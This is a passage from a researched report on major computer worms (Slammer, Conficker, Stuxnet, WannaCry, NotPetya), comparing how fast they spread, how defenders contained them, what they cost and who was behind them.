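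The two best-known figures for Slammer therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. The figure of 75,000 infections is a count from monitors, which recorded 74,856 distinct addresses in the first 30 minutes. The true number was certainly higher. Nobody observed Slammer infecting 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, but that figure is a sound inference from how much of the internet its packets must have covered by then.

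### Damage without a payload

Slammer caused harm by sending too much traffic and tying up database servers. It had no payload and did not delete or steal anything.

Most of the trouble began inside the affected organizations. A few infected machines could fill a site's connection with outgoing packets and cut off every other computer there. The traffic also overwhelmed routers and switches, which had to process a huge number of small packets, each sent to a new destination. Several switches in Berkeley's computer science department still needed resetting after staff had removed the infected machines.

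Some of these networks supported essential services. In Bellevue, Washington, emergency dispatchers lost the terminals they used to enter 911 calls. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed. Airlines cancelled flights, and the worm interfered with elections. The internet's main long-distance links mostly kept working, despite several reports of disruption.

These effects came from only 75,000 infected machines and a worm whose author had not tried to cause damage. Moore, Paxson and colleagues thought that a malicious payload or a more widespread vulnerability would have made the consequences far more severe. They also worried about a quieter worm. Slammer was easy to notice because it never stopped sending packets. They estimated that if it had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have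 been found.

### Too fast for people

Network administrators reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Many sites blocked Slammer's packets within an hour, and Weaver and colleagues date the first substantial response to two or three hours after the start. Blocking was unusually easy because the packets were easy to recognize and used a port that few essential services needed. If Slammer had attacked web servers, the same kind of filter would have blocked ordinary web traffic too and might have done more harm than the worm.

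The filters relieved the congestion but prevented hardly any infections, because even the earliest came long after Slammer had reached almost every vulnerable machine. The researchers estimated that defenders had 30 seconds to a minute in which to act, and nobody can notice a new worm, work out what it is and reconfigure a network in that time. Once Slammer was loose, people could only clean up. They could have prevented the infections by installing the patch during the previous six months.

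Slammer's speed also put less widely used software at risk. Security specialists had thought that programs installed on fewer than about 20,000 machines were fairly safe from worms that guess addresses, because guesses would rarely succeed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in less than an hour. The Witty worm confirmed the risk fourteen months after Slammer, when it infected 12,000 machines.

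### How fast containment has to be

If people are too slow, automatic systems might still contain a worm. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues used simulations to work out how quickly such a system would have to react. They based the simulations on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten attempts a second, and compared two methods. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so every new infection needs a new entry on the list. Content filtering blocks any packet that contains a recognizable piece of the worm, so a single update works against every copy.

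They first assumed ideal conditions, in which every machine on the internet takes part and receives each warning at the same time. Under those conditions, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours to keep infections below 1% for 24 hours.

The 20-minute limit follows from the growth equation. With Code Red's numbers, an infected machine takes an average of 1/b, or about 20 minutes, to find its first victim. If the system cuts the machine off sooner, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out; otherwise it keeps growing.

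Faster worms leave much less time to react. At 100 attempts a second, blacklisting had to react within three minutes to keep infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering had to react within two minutes. This last case is close to Slammer, because 360,000 machines making 1,000 attempts a second each produce nearly the same growth rate as 75,000 making 4,000. Blacklisting would have had to cut off each machine infected by Slammer within 8 to 14 seconds.

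The results were worse under realistic conditions, in which only some networks take part. When three-quarters of customer networks used content filtering with a two-hour reaction time, Code Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by large internet providers worked better because most traffic passes through them. When the 40 largest took part, infections stayed below 5%.

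However, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% when a worm made 100 attempts a second, no matter how quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, and the worm got through on the remaining 0.3%. Slammer made 40 times as many attempts per machine. The simulations leave out the congestion that slowed Slammer, but it set in too late to give defenders much more time.

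Moore and colleagues concluded that containment would have to be automatic, start within minutes and cover nearly every route across the internet. They called building such a system "a daunting task".

### The theoretical limit

Slammer wasted nearly all its packets because only 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. Even at the start, only about one attempt in 57,000 could succeed. A worm carrying a list of all its targets' addresses would not have to search. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues estimated that such a worm could infect most vulnerable servers on the internet in less than 30 seconds.

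Two years later, they reported that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, using measured internet delays and the sending rates of computers that the Witty worm had infected. The simulated worm reached 95% of the machines in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. A packet took about 100 milliseconds on average to cross the internet, so the worm reached 95% of the machines in about the time of five crossings. Worms can hardly get much faster than this, because they can't spread faster than packets travel.

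At the time of publication, nobody had reported a worm of this kind outside a simulation. The half-second figure also excludes the time an attacker would need beforehand to compile a list of a million vulnerable machines, which might take months to do unnoticed. The list would start to go out of date immediately, as owners patched or replaced their computers.

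## Conficker, 2008, and Stuxnet, 2010

Slammer reached nearly all its targets in ten minutes but had no payload. Two later worms show that the number of computers a worm infects can be a poor guide to its effect. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, took over millions of Windows computers, but its author hardly used them. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, also spread between computers, but its payload was meant for a single uranium enrichment plant in Iran.

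### A month after the patch

Conficker used a flaw in Windows that let it take over a computer without any action by the user. Attackers had probably been exploiting the flaw since August 2008. Microsoft considered the flaw dangerous enough to patch on 23 October, outside its monthly schedule, and warned that somebody could write a worm to exploit it. Conficker appeared four weeks later, on 20 or 21 November. These dates come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history of the outbreak commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security.

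For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed the monitoring network of the research institute SRI, nearly all of them carrying older malicious programs. The hourly count began to rise at 6 p.m., as Conficker arrived, and reached 115,000 by 9 the next morning. Conficker's doubling time over those 15 hours was probably between about 54 minutes (if it grew from a single computer) and 2 hours 50 minutes (if it grew from 3,000), so it spread more slowly than Code Red.

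By late December, SRI estimated that 1 million to 1.5 million computers were infected. In January, the security firm Qualys found that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. People with pirated copies of Windows were especially unlikely to install it.

A second version, Conficker B, came out on 29 December. It also guessed weak passwords on shared folders and copied itself onto USB drives, which carried it to computers it could not otherwise have reached, including some inside the US government. Conficker infected computers in the British, French and German armed forces. Someone who saved files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer could reinfect it by plugging the drive back in. Unlike Slammer, Conficker used little of a machine's processing power or network connection, so owners had few reasons to notice it.

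Nobody knows exactly how many computers Conficker infected. A year after its release, about 6 million internet addresses showed infections with the first two versions, and the Rendon Group gives a range of 5 million to 13 million computers. The security company F-Secure estimated a peak of 15 million, which others thought too high. Addresses are a poor guide to the number of computers because several computers can share one address, and a single computer can appear under many. Monitors recorded 223 million different addresses in 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). Ten million is a reasonable round number, but the true figure could be half that.

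### Blocking the command channel

The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines under one party's control. To receive instructions from its author, Conficker generated a list of 250 internet domain names every day and tried to contact them. The author could reach the machines by registering any one of these domains, so defenders had to block all 250 each day. Researchers worked out how the program made its lists and could then produce them in advance. They could not take over the botnet by registering a domain themselves, because the author had protected the instructions with encryption.

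In late 2008, the security firm FireEye had tried to combat Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam, by blocking domains. It stayed ahead of the criminals for about two weeks, but they regained control when it could no longer afford to continue.

The defenders against Conficker avoided much of this cost. In late January 2009, T. J. Campana of Microsoft asked Neustar, which managed .biz domains, to block those on Conficker's lists. Neustar's Rodney Joffe then asked ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN agreed, though it had never received such a request. Researchers, domain companies and officials met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February and became the core of the Conficker Working Group, which had no official sponsor and relied on volunteers. The Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block the listed .cn domains, though the group had expected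 them to be difficult.

The group announced itself on 12 February, twelve weeks after the worm's release. It had already registered every domain on the lists for the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest.

Four days later, the author, who was evidently following the news, released a new version that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Conficker C, which researchers identified by early March, generated 50,000 domains a day, and each machine tried 500 of them. The list covered more than 100 national domains, such as .in for India, and the managers of each had their own rules. Conficker C also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another.

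Conficker C would start using the longer list on 1 April, which left the group less than three weeks to win the cooperation of over 100 countries. Some managers wanted court orders, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most cooperated in the end. The group had also missed two domains on the older lists by mistake, on 10 and 17 March. The worm's author moved nearly a million machines to Conficker C that month, and one member of the group wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c".

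### 1 April 2009

The start date in Conficker C's code became a news story. Phillip Porras, a research director at SRI, told the New York Times that in the worst case Conficker could become a weapon able to disrupt "not just countries, but the Internet itself". *60 Minutes* ran a segment on the worm.

The Working Group was less worried about 1 April, which was only the first day on which Conficker C would use its longer list of domains. An author planning an attack had little reason to choose a day when everyone was watching. The group told journalists in a fact sheet that no major events were planned. On 1 April, the group blocked the domains and no attack occurred.

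A week later, the author used the direct links between machines to send out Conficker E. This version installed a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product that frightened people into paying $50 to $100. The author programmed Conficker E to remove itself on 3 May. Asghari and colleagues write that nearly a million people bought the fake product, and that in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the $72 million fraud. Conficker can account for only some of those sales, since Conficker C was on about a million machines at most and many of their owners must have refused to pay.

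No new version followed, and the author eventually abandoned the botnet.

### Why the author did so little

Nearly all the Working Group members interviewed for the Rendon Group's history thought they had kept the worm's author from controlling the botnet. They were judging their own work, but the record largely supports them. Millions of machines with the first two versions never received an update. Blocking domains cannot fully explain the outcome, because the author could still reach the machines with Conficker C directly. The author used these machines, several times as many as Slammer had infected, only for spam and fraud. The Rendon Group comments that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest".

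Some researchers thought the publicity had scared the author into settling for a quick profit. Others thought the author had planned all along to rent out the machines, which would explain why Conficker E removed itself after a month. Other theories were that Conficker was a decoy to draw attention away from more profitable criminal software, a test of the world's defenses, or a weapon a government was holding in reserve.

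A commercial motive fits the evidence best. The botnet's only known use was fraud, and an attack that disrupted the internet would have brought more police attention without an obvious way to make money. The original version also checked for a Ukrainian keyboard before running, which suggests an author in or near Ukraine who wanted to avoid breaking local laws. There is little public evidence that a government was involved.

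The length of Conficker's deployment lag depends on the worm's purpose. If the purpose was to rent machines to fraudsters, the lag was about four and a half months, from November to April. If the author intended something larger, the worm was never used at that scale, even though it had reached more than a million machines within about six weeks.

### Infected for years

The Conficker Working Group cut the worm's author off from the infected computers, but it considered its failure to remove the worm from them its biggest failure. Conficker made removal harder by disabling Windows updates and blocking access to security companies' websites.

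Asghari and colleagues tracked the infected machines until September 2014 through servers that the defenders had set up at the blocked domains. Nearly a million were still infected almost six years after the outbreak began. Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but the centers had no visible effect on how quickly Conficker disappeared. It seemed to disappear even more slowly than people were replacing their Windows XP computers.

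Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without an owner did not justify contacting customers. But the infected machines were still vulnerable to other attackers, and some also belonged to GameOver Zeus, a botnet that criminals were still fighting to control in 2014.

### Stuxnet's target

Stuxnet targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which used thousands of centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the form needed for reactor fuel or, at higher concentrations, for bombs. Sergey Ulasen of the security company VirusBlokAda announced the worm's discovery on 12 July 2010. Press investigations attribute it to the United States and Israel, in an operation called Olympic Games.

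Stuxnet copied itself to vulnerable Windows computers whether or not they had anything to do with Iran. Its payload did nothing on almost all of them, because it acted only if it found industrial controllers set up like those that ran the centrifuges at Natanz.

Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* divides Stuxnet's sabotage into an attack on the pressure in the centrifuges and an attack on the speed of their rotors. According to Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), the change in speed made the metal shake until it broke apart. During the attack, the worm showed the plant's operators readings recorded weeks earlier, so everything looked normal, and the managers blamed human error for the damage.

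### Where the years went

Getting Stuxnet to copy itself was a small part of the work of building it. Aanonsen, who relies mainly on books by the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter, reports that American and Israeli agencies spent several years planning and running simulations. Unnamed experts quoted in the online essay *Stuxnet* say that Israel ran centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's at its Dimona nuclear site and tested the worm on them. This is plausible, since the makers could hardly have predicted how the centrifuges would break without a test, but the evidence is secondhand.

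The governments have not published what they spent. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) tried to estimate the costs to both sides independently. She recalls in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that she concluded the attackers had probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. She stresses that these are order-of-magnitude estimates, partly because successful attackers seldom reveal their failed attempts.

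Stuxnet's greatest expense was intelligence, according to Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). The attackers had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person without writing it down, so attackers can't steal it by breaking into a computer. Collecting it takes human spies, which is expensive and risky.

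Halstead and Righetti see exploits as the main obstacle to worms that destroy data. Stuxnet's makers needed exploits too, but they also had to know how to damage a centrifuge without being noticed, which they could not have learned from any exploit.

Stuxnet took years to prepare but probably had an effect within about eight months of its release. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) dates the earliest releases to June and July 2009, and Iran was replacing large numbers of centrifuges by the end of that year or early in the next. Conficker had reached many more machines in a few weeks. Its author could have used them to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites, because any ordinary computer can do these things. Breaking a centrifuge required someone to understand the plant, and infecting another ten million computers would not have brought Conficker's author any closer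 to doing it.

The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton replied that influential cases are worth studying even if they are atypical, and pointed out that Russian cyberattacks had caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Even so, Stuxnet's cost is limited evidence of what other attacks cost, because sabotaging a secret plant while hiding the cause is unusually demanding, and a cruder attack on a better-known system might cost far less.

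### What Natanz lost

According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, early reports claimed that Stuxnet had set back Iran's nuclear program by three to five years. The best physical evidence suggested a much smaller effect. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. These centrifuges often broke anyway, but not usually in such numbers, and Albright and his colleagues considered Stuxnet a possible cause.

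By February 2011 they were more confident and called the effect "significant", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Natanz had about 9,000 centrifuges installed, so Iran had lost roughly one in nine. Iran might also have had trouble replacing them. The Iran Times quotes an estimate that Iran had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type and had already used enough for about 11,000, including those that broke.

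But Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium kept growing, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet had caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", and Slayton estimated that it delayed the program by less than three months.

Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London went further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), arguing that the evidence easily refuted the claim that Stuxnet had stalled Iran's nuclear program. The worm may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Physics Today's summary of her work, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013).

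The growth of the stockpile rules out a delay of several years, but it doesn't prove that Stuxnet had no effect, because nobody knows how much uranium Iran would have enriched without it. A delay of weeks or months is the most defensible estimate. Slayton estimates that each side valued the nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, even a two-month delay would be worth over $1.5 billion to the attackers, probably more than the operation cost. But she also thinks the attack strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own cyber operations.

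The United States turned to a worm partly because Israel was pressing for a military strike on Natanz. Israel and the United States bombed the plant in June 2025.

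## WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry used an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written and somebody else had leaked online. This left WannaCry's makers with less work to do, whereas Stuxnet's makers had spent years preparing a worm for a single plant. Four weeks after the leak, WannaCry was encrypting files in at least 100 countries and disrupting hospitals across England.

### From spy tool to worm

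The exploit, EternalBlue, attacked the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. Halstead and Righetti reconstructed its history from press reports. NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the vulnerability and writing the code, finishing by 2012 at the latest. The agency then used EternalBlue for surveillance and counterterrorism for at least five years.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit along with many other NSA tools, and sold or leaked them in 2016 and 2017. The NSA told Microsoft about the vulnerability early in 2017. Microsoft normally credits whoever discovers a flaw, but it named nobody in its patch, as Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world* points out.

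| Date | Event | Time before the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 or earlier | The NSA has a working version of EternalBlue | about 5 years |
| 9 February 2017 | Researchers find an early WannaCry that cannot spread by itself | 92 days |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the patch | 59 days |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 28 days |
| 9 May 2017 | The security company RiskSense publishes its own version of the exploit | 3 days |
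| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry starts to spread | 0 |

Owners of vulnerable computers had 59 days to install the patch, about a third as long as before Slammer. Most computers installed it automatically, but some users and companies put off updates, as Microsoft (2017) noted on the day of the outbreak.

The attackers had 28 days to prepare WannaCry if they first got EternalBlue from the public leak. According to an FBI affidavit quoted in emptywheel's *In media res* (2018), RiskSense had worked out how the exploit functioned and released its own version so that security testers could check their clients' systems. By 9 May, an attacker could use that version instead of the NSA's own files.

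WannaCry took longer than 28 days to develop, because the ransomware existed before it could spread. The affidavit, which the Department of Justice has published, describes three versions, first seen in February, April and May. The May version added the ability to spread. The FBI concluded that the same people had probably written all three, since the changes between them would have been hard to make without the original source code. They spent 156 minutes editing the second version's ransom note and four minutes editing the third's.

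The United States blames North Korea for the attack. In 2018 it charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, with taking part in it as a member of a government-sponsored team known as the Lazarus Group, according to the Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*.

The EternalBlue exploit worked for about five years before anyone used it on a mass scale, because the NSA wanted it for spying, which works only if the target doesn't notice. WannaCry's own deployment lag was probably very short, since nobody is known to have seen the self-spreading version before the day it went around the world.

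### How it spread

WannaCry spread without any action by the user. Each copy searched the local network and random internet addresses for Windows computers without the patch, and broke into them with EternalBlue. It then installed itself through DoublePulsar, another leaked NSA tool, which gave it complete control of the machine. The new copy encrypted the victim's files, displayed a demand for payment in bitcoin and began searching for more computers, as Chernikova and colleagues outline in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022).

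The security company Kaspersky found that 98% of affected computers ran Windows 7 and fewer than 0.1% ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. Nearly all the victims could therefore have protected themselves with the March patch. XP had seemed especially exposed, but in laboratory tests XP machines tended to crash before the worm could install itself.

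Nguyen, Alain and colleagues (2024), in *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, measured the worm's speed on an isolated network of 50 virtual Windows 7 computers. In ten runs, each starting from one infected machine, WannaCry took an average of 836 seconds, or about 14 minutes, to infect all 50. Almost a fifth of the infections came from a machine that had itself been infected less than 50 seconds earlier, which leaves very little time to isolate a computer before it infects another.

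The number of infected machines did not grow exponentially in these tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network was too small, which is plausible, since 50 machines allow fewer than six doublings. When they spread the same 50 computers across a much larger range of addresses, the average time rose to 27 minutes. Like Slammer, WannaCry mostly scanned addresses where there was nothing to infect. The experiment is a good guide to how fast the worm could spread through an office, but it can't show how fast the worm crossed the internet.

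### The kill switch

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, returned from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. on Friday 12 May to find NHS organizations across the country reporting ransomware. He obtained a copy, ran it on a test machine and saw it try to contact an unregistered web domain, so he registered the domain.

Registering the domain was a routine step for Hutchins, as he explains in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). Many malicious programs receive instructions through domains, as Conficker did, and a researcher who registers one can count the infected machines and warn their owners. Hutchins had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year.

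Each copy of WannaCry tried to reach the domain before doing anything else, and quit if it got an answer. Hutchins had stopped new copies from encrypting files or spreading when he registered the domain, but he didn't know it yet. A researcher at another company was puzzled that he could not get the same sample to run. At about 6:30 p.m. a colleague who had looked at the code told Hutchins that registering the domain had set off the encryption, which caused some panic. Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint had just posted that the registration prevented it. Hutchins ran the worm twice to find out who was right. It did nothing when it could reach the domain, and encrypted his test machine when the domain was blocked.

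Records of attempts to look up the domain show that the outbreak began at about 9 a.m. British time. Halstead and Righetti say the kill switch was activated at around 4 p.m., which fits Hutchins's account. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, puts it in the evening, perhaps because that was when people learned of it. Defenders therefore took about seven hours to stop WannaCry, and did so before they understood it.

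Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it checked the domain. Hutchins thought it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some test systems answer every request for a domain, even one that does not exist, so a program that gets an answer from an unregistered domain can tell that it is in a test system. Because WannaCry always used the same domain, one registration made every copy behave as if it were in a test system. The group may also have wanted a way to stop the worm.

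The discovery of WannaCry's kill switch was less of a fluke than newspapers made it seem. Researchers register suspicious domains so often that somebody was bound to register this one, according to Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017). It was lucky, though, that registering the domain stopped the worm from spreading.

The defense was also fragile. Attackers repeatedly flooded the domain's servers with traffic, and the worm would have started working again if the servers had gone offline. About a day later, somebody released copies that checked different domains, but researchers registered those domains before the copies could spread far. Hutchins warned that an attacker could remove the check altogether.

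### How many computers

The National Audit Office reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives over 300,000 computers in 150 countries. Halstead and Righetti use 230,000 computers.

These figures are less direct than they appear. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), an analysis by the company that employed Hutchins, says the figure of 200,000 presumably came from the company's own records of traffic to the domain. Those records began when Hutchins registered the domain, which also stopped the worm from encrypting files on machines that could reach it. The records therefore include both computers that WannaCry had already encrypted, which contacted the domain when they restarted, and computers that it broke into later but did not encrypt. Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm had encrypted "a few hundred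 thousand" machines before the kill switch, which is probably right to within a factor of two or three.

The doubling time is also uncertain. To get from one machine to 230,000 in seven hours, WannaCry would have had to double about every 24 minutes, much like Code Red. Halstead and Righetti use 1.2 hours, citing Chernikova and colleagues. At that rate, infections would have grown only 57-fold in seven hours, so the worm would have had to start on about 4,000 machines. Both figures could be right if the worm spread quickly at first and then slowed. Either way, it spread more than a hundred times more slowly than Slammer, which left time for someone to find the kill switch.

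About 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that were vulnerable before the patch. Nobody knows how many were still unpatched on 12 May, but WannaCry had almost certainly not reached most of them when it stopped spreading. It therefore has no spread time comparable to Slammer's, which is the time Slammer took to reach most of the computers vulnerable to it.

Traffic to the kill-switch domain gives some idea of how much further WannaCry could have spread. In the first two weeks, Kryptos Logic recorded about 727,000 internet addresses that probably belonged to victims. It estimated that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections". In a December 2017 follow-up, Kryptos Logic reported that the domain had received about 900 million contacts.

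These totals are not counts of computers. Internet addresses are as poor a guide to the number of computers as they were for Conficker. A computer that WannaCry broke into but left alone also remained unpatched, so another copy could break into it again the next day. At one organization, the traffic began with a single infection on 18 May and reached almost 150,000 contacts a week later. Kryptos Logic guessed that at least 15,000 machines were responsible.

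Halstead and Righetti infer that WannaCry might have infected 50 to 200 times as many computers without the kill switch. They base this on the figure of 14 to 16 million and the company's claim that tens of millions of machines were at risk. They call their model simple and unreliable, and the low end of their range counts repeat infections as separate machines. Kryptos Logic's own estimate that 2 to 3 million computers were spared is a better starting point. It suggests that the worm would have encrypted roughly ten times as many machines as it did. The true figure could be higher, because each of those machines would have attacked others, or lower, because their owners would have had a much stronger reason to disconnect and patch.

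### The National Health Service

The NHS became WannaCry's best-known victim, though the attackers did not single it out. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. on 12 May, about the time the kill switch took effect.

The worm disrupted 81 of the 236 trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It also infected 603 other NHS organizations, including 595 family doctors' practices, according to Tripwire's *WannaCry affected 34% of NHS trusts in England, investigation finds*, a summary of the National Audit Office's findings. The NHS cancelled about 19,500 medical appointments, and five hospitals had to divert ambulances, as Hern (2017) reported in the Guardian. The head of the National Audit Office called the attack relatively unsophisticated, and his office concluded that "basic IT security" could have prevented the worst of it. The Department of Health had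 been warned about cyberattacks on the NHS a year earlier.

Estimates of the cost in England differ by a factor of about 16. A peer-reviewed study by Ghafur and colleagues (2019), which Halstead and Righetti cite, estimated it at £5.9 million, counting only hospitals and other specialist care. The Department of Health estimated £92 million. Halstead and Righetti extrapolated from the lower figure to estimate worldwide damage at about $1 billion. They say that this took several highly subjective assumptions and that they have little confidence in the result.

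### Was the exploit the hard part?

Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. For years, few people outside the most capable intelligence agencies had an exploit as powerful as EternalBlue, until the leak made it available to everyone. The list of major worms they use has none between 2009 and the leak. WannaCry appeared within a month of the leak, and NotPetya, a second worm based on EternalBlue, within eleven weeks. They take this as evidence for their view that such exploits are the main obstacle.

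Prices support this view. Brokers who sell to governments pay between $1 million and $7 million for an exploit of this class, whereas a ransomware payload like WannaCry's now costs about $1,000. North Korea may have had equally good exploits of its own and been saving them for espionage, since a leaked exploit with a patch already available would have been much less of a loss. But that would also mean such exploits were scarce, even for a state.

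The labor involved is weaker evidence. Halstead and Righetti assume that one to five NSA analysts worked on EternalBlue for a year, or 12 to 60 person-months. For WannaCry they assume one to five people working for three to five months, or 3 to 25 person-months. If the two teams were the same size, the exploit took only about two and a half to four times as much work as everything else, far less than the tenfold gap that many of their survey respondents gave. Working time is an imperfect measure, though, because far fewer people can find a flaw like this one than can write ransomware.

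EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the leak, used seven of the stolen NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two, and some observers thought it was the more complex worm. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within a few weeks, after journalists took an interest. EternalRocks shows that somebody besides WannaCry's developers could build such a worm in about a month. If one person of ordinary ability built it, building a worm is fairly easy once the exploits are available, but nobody knows how many people worked on it or how skilled they were.

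WannaCry's flaws are evidence that building a ransomware worm was not trivial, even for a state-sponsored team. The team left in a check that let a stranger switch the worm off. Ransomware usually gives each victim a separate bitcoin address so that the criminals can see who has paid, as Hutchins explained on the podcast Darknet Diaries, but WannaCry had no automatic way to match payments to victims. By early August 2017, about 330 victims had paid a total of just over $140,000. By comparison, North Korean hackers had stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a single targeted attack the year before.

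These mistakes may reflect haste more than difficulty. Hutchins sees signs in the code that WannaCry was unfinished and got out before its authors meant to release it. If so, they might have fixed both faults in a few more weeks.

The strongest evidence against the argument is that no lone hacker released anything comparable. Halstead and Righetti's survey respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers, and individuals had regularly released destructive worms between 1998 and 2005. After April 2017 all of them could download EternalBlue, yet the two worms that did serious damage came from states. Halstead and Righetti accept that building the worm must therefore have been a real obstacle. They estimate that an individual professional who had the exploit would have a 1% to 20% chance of building the worm within a year, but that an individual would have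 almost no chance of developing the exploit.

They also suggest that individuals ran out of time, because a worm would have worked for only about three months after the leak, until most people had installed the patch. The traffic to Hutchins's domain makes this less convincing, because it shows that WannaCry was still breaking into unpatched computers on a large scale six months after the outbreak. A new worm would therefore have found plenty of victims.

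Some people who could have built a worm may not have wanted to, because a worm that makes headlines attracts the police and prompts people to patch, so it is harder to keep making money from the same flaw. Grooten (2018) wrote in Virus Bulletin that criminals often used EternalBlue in other kinds of malicious software, and that security companies were detecting it more often a year after WannaCry than before. In October 2017 a smaller worm, Bad Rabbit, used another exploit from the leak to hit more than 200 organizations, mainly in Russia and Ukraine, according to The Hacker News (2017).

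The exploit was probably the scarcest component, since nothing on WannaCry's scale had appeared for eight years before the leak. WannaCry's developers also needed working ransomware, which they already had when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. An attacker starting from nothing that day would have needed considerably longer than the 28 days between the leak and the outbreak.

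## NotPetya, June 2017

On 27 June 2017, 46 days after WannaCry, another worm carrying the EternalBlue exploit started destroying data on computers in Ukraine. It looked like Petya, ransomware from the year before, and got the name NotPetya once researchers realized it was different. Several governments attribute it to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, according to EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident*. Security companies call the unit's hackers Sandworm and link them to the 2015 and 2016 power cuts in Ukraine.

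WannaCry had attacked any vulnerable computer it found. NotPetya's makers aimed at one country, and their worm still reached at least 65.

### Half a year of preparation

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), dates the start of work on NotPetya to December 2016, when Sandworm released a worm that could spread across a network and encrypt its machines. As a test, the group attacked two financial institutions through a software supplier between January and March 2017. By May it had broken into the small family firm in Kyiv that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. At least one of the firm's servers had gone more than four years without an update.

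In May the attackers also used M.E.Doc's server to send XData, a smaller encrypting program that hit 134 victims. The Ukrainian security expert Victor Zhora suspects this was a trial run to map the victims' networks.

M.E.Doc's customers received an infected update on 22 June. Accounts differ on whether it already contained NotPetya or only a backdoor, a hidden way in that the attackers later used to send the worm. The attackers waited until 27 June, the day before a public holiday in Ukraine, to start the worm.

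### Why patched computers fell

Microsoft's patch against EternalBlue was 105 days old when NotPetya struck, and WannaCry had given owners a strong reason to install it. *Pirates without Borders* (2020), by the Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, notes that many firms still put off updates for fear that they would interfere with other software. NotPetya also infected computers that had the patch.

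NotPetya used stolen passwords to spread. When somebody logged in to a Windows computer, the system kept the password in memory so that the user did not have to retype it for email or shared folders. NotPetya included a version of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for reading such passwords, and used them to log in to other computers on the same network. The patch didn't prevent this, because logging in with a correct password doesn't exploit the flaw it fixes. The Morris worm had also exploited passwords and trust between machines in 1988.

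An administrator's password was the most useful because it might work on every machine in a company. If an administrator had recently used an infected computer, that one computer could be enough to bring down the whole network. NotPetya could infect nearly all the computers a company owned, unlike Slammer, which could infect only unpatched machines.

The attackers apparently tried to limit the worm's spread. According to *NotPetya (2017)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia, they meant it to spread only through internal networks, probably to keep it aimed at Ukraine. However, a multinational company's internal network may connect its Kyiv office to its offices in other countries.

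### Too late to pull the plug

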